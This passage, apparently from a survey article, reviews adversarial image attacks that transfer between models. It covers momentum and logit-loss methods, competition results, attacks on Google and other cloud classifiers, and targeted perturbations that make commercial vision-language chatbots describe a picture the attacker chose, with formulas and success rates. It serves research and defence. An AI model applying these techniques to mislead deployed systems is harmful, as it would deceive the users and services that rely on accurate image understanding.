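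The ensemble attack reached the target on only 63% to 99% of images, even on its own surrogates. This can happen because the attack averages the surrogates' probabilities. If three surrogates give the target a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is already down to 0.29, so fooling the fourth network would lower the loss only a little more.

### Leaving one region and entering another

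An untargeted change only has to move the image out of the region that the hidden model assigns to the true class, while a targeted change has to move it into the region for one particular wrong class. Liu and colleagues found that the boundary of the true class's region is much more similar across networks than the layout of the wrong classes beyond it.

They first compared the networks' gradients, which were almost perpendicular for most images. A tiny step along one network's gradient should therefore hardly affect another network's scores, so it is puzzling that untargeted examples transfer at all. To investigate, they altered a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. These directions define a plane of altered images, and they plotted the label that each network gave at every point.

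In that plane, the boundaries around the correct label nearly coincided for all five networks, and they were closer to the original photograph along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A large enough change along the gradient therefore fooled every network. Further out, the networks assigned different labels to the same points. No network gave more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, so a targeted attack within it could not produce the other 979 or more. A one-step attack searches only a single line, where even fewer labels appear.

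The networks did sometimes give the same wrong label. All three ResNets gave "orange" as their first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient, so a targeted attack aiming for "orange" would presumably have transferred more easily than one aiming for most other labels.

The group drew a second plane through an image made with the ensemble attack, with ResNet-101 as the hidden network. The four surrogates' regions for the target label overlapped closely. ResNet-101's region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller, so an image near the centre would get the target label from ResNet-101, but one just inside the edge of the surrogates' regions would not. A targeted attack is therefore more likely to transfer if it continues after the surrogate has given the chosen label. Both planes come from the same photograph, so they illustrate this explanation but can't establish how widely it applies.

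### The attack competitions of 2017 and 2018

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised at a leading conference in 2017. Teams submitted untargeted attacks, targeted attacks or defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on newly collected images. Attackers had to prepare for defences they had not seen.

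A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks by adding momentum to the iterated sign attack. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total, g, that also includes past gradients. In its targeted form, each step is

gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇J(xₙ, t) / ‖∇J(xₙ, t)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ − α · sign(gₙ₊₁)),

where μ sets how much weight past gradients keep, and dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute slopes) stops one steep gradient from dominating the total. A slope that changes sign from step to step mostly cancels out, while one that keeps its sign builds up. This makes the attack less likely to follow quirks of the surrogate that appear at only one point.

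Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) report in *CAAD 2018* that momentum helped untargeted examples transfer, but that they saw no targeted transfer at all. They therefore used their 20 steps to reach the targets on networks they expected many defenders to use, and won the targeted track with what was in effect a white-box attack. They report that no other targeted entry transferred either.

Sharma's team won both attack tracks of the next competition, in 2018. The rules doubled the maximum budget to 32 brightness levels but allowed only about one second of computation per image. While preparing their targeted entry, the team tested whether small changes to the momentum attack would make it transfer to NASNet, an undefended network that was not among the surrogates. The table gives the target match rates.

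| Targeted attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.12% | not reported | 0.52% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 0.86% | 42.5% | 71.5% |
| Momentum and gradient smoothing | 29.6% | not reported | not reported |
| All three | 45.9% | not reported | not reported |

For comparison, an untargeted momentum attack with eight surrogates fooled NASNet on 92.9% of images in only seven steps.

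With random resizing, the attack slightly shrinks or enlarges the image and pads its edges before computing each gradient. Attacks designed to work through a camera use similar random transformations. Combining random resizing with a large number of steps raised the match rate from 0.12% to 71.5%, though neither was enough alone. This is probably because each resized copy gives a slightly different gradient, so the attack needs many steps to find a change that works for most copies.

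Gradient smoothing blurs the gradient so that neighbouring pixels tend to move together. It approximates averaging the gradient over many shifted copies of the image but needs only one gradient computation, so it suited the time limit. Sharma and colleagues said they didn't understand why it worked so well.

Their untargeted entry shows that a specific wrong answer sometimes carries over very easily. It used a network that a team in the 2017 competition had trained to produce perturbations directly. This generator blurred fine textures, added patterns like jigsaw pieces, and made the classifiers in those earlier tests label almost everything "jigsaw puzzle". Sharma's team exploited this in their own defence by replacing the answer "jigsaw puzzle" with the second most probable class, which raised accuracy against the generator from 23.8% to 42.0%. The generator's training had found a wrong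 answer that many networks share, but a targeted attacker has to use the label he is given.

### More steps and a loss that does not fade

The view that targeted examples hardly transfer lasted several more years. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, attributed it mainly to the common practice of stopping attacks after a few steps. They found that simple attacks transfer surprisingly well if they run long enough, without extra data or a specially trained model for each target. Sharma's results had already shown that longer attacks help, though at twice the usual budget, and that extra steps are of little use without something like random resizing to stop the attack from overfitting. Zhao's group also combined the longer attack with simple methods that help transfer.

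Their other change was to replace the cross-entropy loss with the simplest possible loss based on the logits, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* also describes. The attack minimises

−z_t,

the target's logit with a minus sign.

Cross-entropy and the logit loss behave differently once the surrogate predicts the target label. If the target's logit is 10 above that of its only serious rival, the cross-entropy slope at the target's logit, p_t − 1, is about −0.00005, and further steps can barely reduce the loss. The slope of the logit loss stays at −1 however confident the surrogate is, so the attack can keep adding evidence for the target. This helps if the hidden model needs more evidence than the surrogate did.

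A sign attack ignores the gradient's size, but if it adds up past gradients without rescaling them, large early gradients can outweigh later ones. Rounding can also reduce the gradient to zero, as it did for FGSM on distilled networks. The choice of loss affects the attack's direction, since cross-entropy lowers the scores of the other classes on the surrogate, while the logit loss ignores them. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with κ = 0 has a similar limit to cross-entropy, because it stops changing once the target's score matches the highest other score.

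*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) gives match rates for the logit loss after 20, 100 and 300 steps, in attacks that also used momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. For one pair of ImageNet networks, the rate rose from 31.4% to 64.0% and then 71.8%. For another pair, it rose from 0.3% to 1.0% and then 1.3%. Longer attacks helped for both pairs, but the choice of networks mattered far more.

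The same paper proposes keeping cross-entropy but rescaling the logits, for example by dividing them all by a constant, so that the loss's gradient doesn't fade. The same method recovered the gradients of distilled networks. If dividing by 5 reduces the target's lead from 17 logits to 3.4, its probability falls from almost one to about 0.97, and the gradient is large enough to be useful again.

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) attacks the whole image and a random crop together, and favors perturbations that make the surrogate process the two alike. A perturbation that produces the target from any part of the picture depends less on the content of the original photograph. Adding this method to one that pastes the image onto randomly chosen 3D objects raised match rates by 6% on average.

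### Generators and better surrogates

The attacks above compute each image's perturbation from scratch. A generator is a network that learns to produce the perturbation in a single pass, so the attacker does most of the computation beforehand. Naseer and colleagues (2021) trained generators to make a surrogate respond to altered images as it does to real images of the target class. Such generators need extra training images and often a separate network for each target, requirements that Zhao's group wanted to avoid.

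M3D, a later generator method, is meant to account for possible differences between the surrogate and the hidden model. It trains the generator against two classifiers and limits how much their outputs can differ on the altered images. The reasoning is that a perturbation that works on two classifiers whose outputs could have differed is more likely to work on a third.

Attackers can also improve the surrogate. A convolutional network trained to resist very small perturbations is a better surrogate for targeted attacks than an ordinary one, including when the attacked network has a quite different design. Other methods fine-tune the surrogate so that its loss changes more gradually, or mix the internal features of clean images into those of the altered image during the attack. All of these methods make it harder for the attack to succeed by exploiting details peculiar to one network.

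If the attacker can query the hidden model, they can train a surrogate on its outputs. Kurakin and colleagues explain that this makes transfer more likely, because the surrogate learns the hidden model's own boundaries. The attacker can also search for adversarial examples through queries alone, without first training a surrogate. This usually takes much longer for each image, so it suits an attacker who needs only a few examples. A pure transfer attack needs no queries before the attacker submits the finished image.

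### Transfer rates in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive recent comparison in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran published attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255, mostly using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The hidden models included five defences as well as transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate. Convolutional networks such as ResNet instead scan the image with small filters.

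The table compares three attacks. L2T, designed for untargeted attacks, learns which combination of image transformations to use at each step. Everywhere, published in 2025, divides the image into small regions and tries to make the target class appear in all of them, so that the attack works whichever regions the hidden model relies on. M3D is the generator method described above.

| Hidden model | L2T, untargeted | L2T, targeted | Everywhere, targeted | M3D, targeted |
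|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 95.1% | 80.5% | 64.2% | 89.2% |
| Inception v3 (convolutional) | 90.7% | 79.4% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 63.2% | 41.5% | 23.0% | 32.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 86.4% | 84.3% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 88.0% | 93.6% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| Guided denoiser | 85.5% | 86.8% | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 48.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
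| Randomised smoothing | 39.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| NRP (purifier) | 80.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| DiffPure (purifier) | 42.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Wang and colleagues give only one formula for attack success, and it counts any misclassification. Their targeted columns, however, must count only images classified as the target class. Their adversarially trained model misclassifies about 40% of images under even the weakest untargeted attacks, so the 0.2% rate for targeted attacks would be hard to explain if it included every misclassification.

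On undefended models, a chosen wrong answer now often carries over. The targeted version of L2T succeeded on 41.5% to 93.6% of images for the models in the table, and on Visformer it did better than the untargeted version. An untargeted attacker could have used the targeted attack's images to fool Visformer at least 93.6% of the time. The untargeted attack probably did worse because it ran for 10 steps and the targeted one for 300. The unequal step counts also make the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks look smaller than it would with equal computation.

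The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of hidden model. In results from Wang's group, L2T equals or beats Everywhere on every model, although the group describes Everywhere as the best of the targeted attacks based on image transformations. The plain logit attack reached its target on 2.4% of images for ViT and 10.5% for Swin. It succeeded on only 57.2% of images even on the surrogate, so poor transfer doesn't explain all of its failures on other models. Liu's ensemble method, a breakthrough among convolutional networks in 2016, reached the target on at most 0.9% of images for any of the four transformers tested.

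Most of the defences almost completely stopped targeted attacks from producing the chosen answer. Untargeted transfer was also weak against the adversarially trained model and against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Under a simple iterated attack that transfers poorly, these two defences misclassified 39.7% and 26.2% of images, respectively, and they would probably get many of those images wrong without any attack. L2T raised these error rates by only 9 and 13 percentage points.

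The contrast is clearer with the two purifiers, NRP and DiffPure, which try to remove the perturbation before classification. DiffPure does this by adding noise to the image and reconstructing it with an image-generating model. Untargeted L2T caused errors on 80.2% of images with NRP and 42.1% with DiffPure, 38 and 33 points more than the simple iterated attack, but targeted L2T reached the chosen class less than 3% of the time. As with the printed photographs, altering the image again can spoil a targeted attack while leaving many untargeted errors. Targeted L2T still reached the chosen class on 86.8% of images with the guided denoiser, which won the defence track in 2017.

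One attack in the comparison, OPS, appears to contradict this pattern, with targeted success rates of 36% to 70% on the five defences. But its rates on undefended models other than the surrogate are only 13% to 34%, and no other targeted attack does better on defended models than on undefended ones. The OPS figures for defended models may include any misclassification, so they need checking before use.

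The near-zero rates may also depend on the surrogate. One surrogate in the untargeted tests was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with a method called DRA so that its gradients followed the distribution of real images in each class. Attacks from this surrogate caused errors on 70.8% of images for the adversarially trained model and 85.7% for randomised smoothing, far more than L2T did from an ordinary ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues did not run targeted attacks from the DRA surrogate, so it is unclear how well the defences would resist them.

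## Tests on commercial systems: image classifiers and vision-language models

In the transfer experiments, the attacker knew which labels the hidden model could give, because nearly all the networks used ImageNet's thousand classes. Companies that sell image recognition often keep their list of labels secret as well as their weights, and their services return several labels for each image. An attacker may therefore target a label the service doesn't use, and researchers have to decide which labels are close enough to the target to count as a success.

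### The test on Clarifai

In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested their images on Clarifai, an online image-classification company. They first submitted their 100 original photographs and judged the returned labels to be correct. They then submitted 400 altered versions, 200 targeted and 200 untargeted. For each type of attack, they had made 100 images with a single surrogate, VGG-16, and 100 with an ensemble of four networks.

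The paper reports only that most of the untargeted images misled Clarifai. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the original photograph to 57% of the targeted images made with VGG-16 and 76% of those made with the ensemble, but it gave labels close to the target to only 2% and 18%, respectively. The research network left out of the ensemble gave the exact target label to 38% of the same ensemble images.

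Liu's group judged by eye how close Clarifai's labels were to the target. For a viaduct aimed at "window screen", Clarifai returned "window", "wall" and "decoration". For a rose hip aimed at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, it returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Neither list contains the target, but Clarifai may have had no label for a stupa, so counting only exact matches could have understated the attack's success. On average, the ensemble attack changed the images by nearly twice as much as a budget of 16 allows.

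### Reaching a target through queries

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked Google Cloud Vision without a surrogate model. They wanted it to label a photograph of skiers "dog". The service returns scores only for the labels it lists for an image, and it did not list "dog" for this photograph, so the attackers couldn't tell which changes would bring the photograph closer to that label.

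They therefore started with a photograph of a dog and alternated between two moves. One brought the image closer to the photograph of the skiers, as long as "dog" stayed on the list. The other changed the image slightly to raise the score for "dog". To find a useful change, the attack submits pairs of noisy copies. If s(x) is the target's score, u₁ to uₙ are random noise patterns and σ is the strength of the noise, the estimated gradient is

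(1/2nσ) · Σᵢ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

A pattern gets more weight in the gradient estimate if adding it raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score. When a service returns a score for every class, the attack repeatedly steps along the sign of this estimate and clips the result. This is iterated TGSM without access to the weights.

The final image still looked like the skiers, and no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's top labels for it were "dog" at 91%, "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%. Ilyas and colleagues do not say how many queries this took. On a research network that returned only its top label and score, the same method needed a median of about 50,000 queries per image. At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500 for one of its services, so an attack of that length would have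 cost about $114.

An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), also includes an untargeted attack on the same service. The attack altered a photograph of a rifle to lower the highest score of any gun-related label. Each type of attack was demonstrated on one image, so the results show that both are possible but not which is easier.

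### Four cloud services compared

In the largest comparison, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) altered 200 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, using many combinations of surrogate and attack, and sent them to services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For each service, they listed by hand which labels would count as each class. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose scores tend to be lower.

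An image counted as misclassified if none of the remaining labels fitted its original class, and as matched if one fitted the target class. The table gives the averages for attacks from ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

For Alibaba, more images matched the target than were misclassified. The inclusion argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes one label per image. A service that returns both "dog" and "cat" for a photograph of a cat has matched the target "dog" and still given the correct answer.

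The matched column measures how often the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, because Mao's group treated the surrogate's wrong label as the target, even for untargeted attacks. So the column also doesn't measure how often attackers got a label they had chosen.

The study includes TGSM, a one-step attack that targets the least-likely class. Its misclassification rate was half a percentage point higher than FGSM's, but its match rate was about 3 points lower. The iterated versions of the two attacks caused almost the same number of misclassifications, and the targeted one had a match rate almost 5 points lower. On these services, targeting the least-likely class therefore had little effect on the total number of errors, but it made the service less likely to repeat the surrogate's particular error.

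Mao and colleagues conclude that targeted algorithms transfer worse than untargeted ones, but the size of the change explains the low error rates better than the choice of a target does. The only attacks they classify as targeted, L-BFGS and the Carlini and Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool, which is untargeted but also looks for a small change, caused just as few misclassifications. Targeting may still have affected the match rate, which was about 4 points higher for DeepFool.

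The group also tested services that classify faces as male or female. With only two classes, FGSM and TGSM should produce the same image, yet the targeted version's success rate was about 2 points lower in both directions. This is probably because the surrogate misclassified some of the unaltered photographs. For those photographs, the class it rated least likely was the correct one, so the targeted attack pushed them towards the right answer.

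### Later attacks on Google Cloud Vision

Stronger transfer attacks have since made Google's service return the attacker's chosen answer much more often. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced the generator method M3D, used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16 brightness levels. Averaged over 100 images, M3D's success rate was 24% for owls (compared with 0% for TTP, an older generator), 37% for geese (4%), 61% for bulldogs (25%), 23% for parachutes (4%) and 47% for street signs (26%).

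According to the text, an attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere among the ten labels that Google returned, although the results table describes the figures as "Top-1". Related labels also counted, so "dog" was a match for a bulldog target. TTP's low rates for owls, geese and parachutes suggest that accidental matches are rare for those classes. Its higher rates for bulldogs and street signs could include some accidental matches, because "dog" and "signage" are broad labels.

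*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) also accepted any of the ten labels. Its attack succeeded on 342 of 500 images (68%), and the baseline attack succeeded on 232. Neither paper reports an untargeted attack on Google's service alongside these results.

### From a target label to a target picture

A vision-language model, such as a chatbot that can describe photographs, takes an image and a question or instruction and answers in ordinary text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so an attacker chooses a description, such as "a child eating cake", instead of a label. Requiring the model to produce exactly those words would be impractical, because the same scene can be described in many ways.

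Attackers therefore use a target picture that shows what they want the model to describe. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to images with similar content. Commercial encoders are secret, so attackers use open ones as surrogates, usually from the CLIP family, which learned from pictures and their captions. If f is the encoder, x the original image and r the target picture, the attacker looks for an x' that solves

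maximise cos(f(x'), f(r)), with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where cos is the cosine similarity, as in the trapdoor detector. A simple way to do this is to repeat the step

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇cos(f(xₙ), f(r)))).

This attack is iterated TGSM with the target's loss replaced by the negative of the similarity. The attacker hopes the commercial model's encoder will also place the altered image near the target picture, so that the model describes the target.

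AttackVLM introduced this approach in 2023. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AttackVLM found matching a target picture works better than matching a target caption. SSA-CWA, also from 2023, had a 22% success rate on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. AnyAttack later added training on a large collection of images.

Li's group examined failed attacks and found that the perturbations were spread evenly over the image, with no recognisable detail. Their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the altered image at each step and matches it to the target picture or a crop of it, using several surrogate encoders together. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on commercial models, which suggests the attack overfitted to the surrogates.

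### Success rates from GPT-4o to GPT-6

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 images from the 2017 attack competition, with a budget of 16 brightness levels. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models and an improved attack, M-Attack-V2, with the same budget and number of images. The first three columns of results come from the 2025 study and the last three from the 2026 one.

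| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (best version) | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | – | – | – | 60% | 61% | 97% |

Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from two studies that used different models to judge success.

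Models that reason before answering resisted the attacks no better. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images against OpenAI's o1, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% against o3. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning happens in text, after the encoder has processed the image. In some cases, o3 detected suspicious marks in the picture but still described the target.

M-Attack succeeded much less often with a smaller perturbation budget. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 82% of images at a budget of 8 and 26% at a budget of 4. Against Claude 3.5, the rates were 5% and 1%. At a budget of 4, every attack that Zhao's group tested, including their own, remained weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

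M-Attack-V2 is designed to make the gradient more stable. Many encoders are transformers with a fixed grid of patches, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients of two crops were almost perpendicular once the crops' overlap fell below 80%. Their attack averages the gradients of ten crops at each step, adds further pictures that resemble the target, and uses momentum. If the part of the gradient that is specific to each crop has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between crops, averaging K crops leaves a variance of at most

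σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, this is 0.19σ², less than a fifth of the variance with one crop. The improvement requires more computation, however. Zhao's group report that M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500, but those 100 steps, with ten crops each, take twice as many gradient computations.

The full M-Attack-V2 attack has a 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra in the paper's main results, but 68% in the comparison that removes its components one at a time. With only 100 images, chance alone could explain a difference of this size, so differences of a few points mean little.

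Results also depend on who runs the attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *SGHA-Attack* that their method achieves stronger targeted transfer than earlier methods on both open and commercial models. It uses a text-to-image model to generate several pictures of the target description. When Zhao's group tested the attack on the three models in the table, it succeeded on only 1% to 3% of images. The group may not have found the best settings for a rival method, so these figures do not refute the original claim, but they make independent testing more important.

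Part of the variation between models may come from their encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested attacks on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and found them most effective when the surrogate was LLaVA's own encoder. A commercial model whose encoder resembles CLIP may therefore be easier to attack, but outsiders can't check this while the encoder remains secret.

### What counts as a match

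To measure the success rates in the table, Li's group had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target picture, then had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The rating instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but are not highly similar, so an attack could count as a success even if the commercial model didn't give the exact description the attacker wanted.

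A second test on 1,000 images shows how much the threshold matters for M-Attack.

| Similarity threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The judge's instructions allow scores above 0.5 only for descriptions of the same subject, so the second row is probably the closest equivalent to a classifier's target match rate. By that measure, M-Attack succeeded on about three-fifths of the images with GPT-4o, which is still a high rate for a model whose weights are secret. The last row requires nearly identical descriptions, which is stricter than any test based on a single label.

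Li and colleagues also hand-labelled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the model's answer, allowing synonyms. With GPT-4o, at least one keyword appeared for 82% of the 100 images, more than half for 54%, and all of them for 13%. The similarity judge had counted 95% as successes, so at least 13 of the 100 images passed with none of the target's keywords in the answer. M-Attack-V2 produced all the keywords for 20% of images with GPT-6 Astra, 16% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

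The judge is lenient, but it still gave AttackVLM a success rate of at most 3% on every model in the comparison, so the much higher rates for M-Attack must come mainly from the perturbation. In the 2026 study, GPT-6.1 Sol was both a judge and one of the models under attack. The judge compares written descriptions without access to the altered image, which reduces the concern about this overlap.

Neither study reports an untargeted success rate, which would require checking whether the answer still describes the original photograph. An answer that included both the skiers in the original and the dog in the target could pass the similarity test without being an untargeted error. Alibaba's service could likewise return both a correct label and the target. Many failed targeted attacks may also have made the answers worse. When three earlier attacks missed their targets, between 6% and 76% of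 the answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", depending on the attack and the model. An attacker who only wanted to prevent an accurate description might accept such an answer.

Zhao's group also tested GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and M-Attack-V2 again did better than the earlier attacks. These and the three models in the table are the newest systems in any of the studies. All the results are for the versions that were public at the time of testing, and the companies can change a model without changing its name.

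Researchers carried out all these attacks as tests, on pictures they had chosen, including those in the chatbot screenshots that Li and colleagues describe as "real-world" scenarios. The experiments show that outsiders can often steer a deployed model's answer towards a chosen subject, but they are not evidence that anyone has used such images to cause harm.
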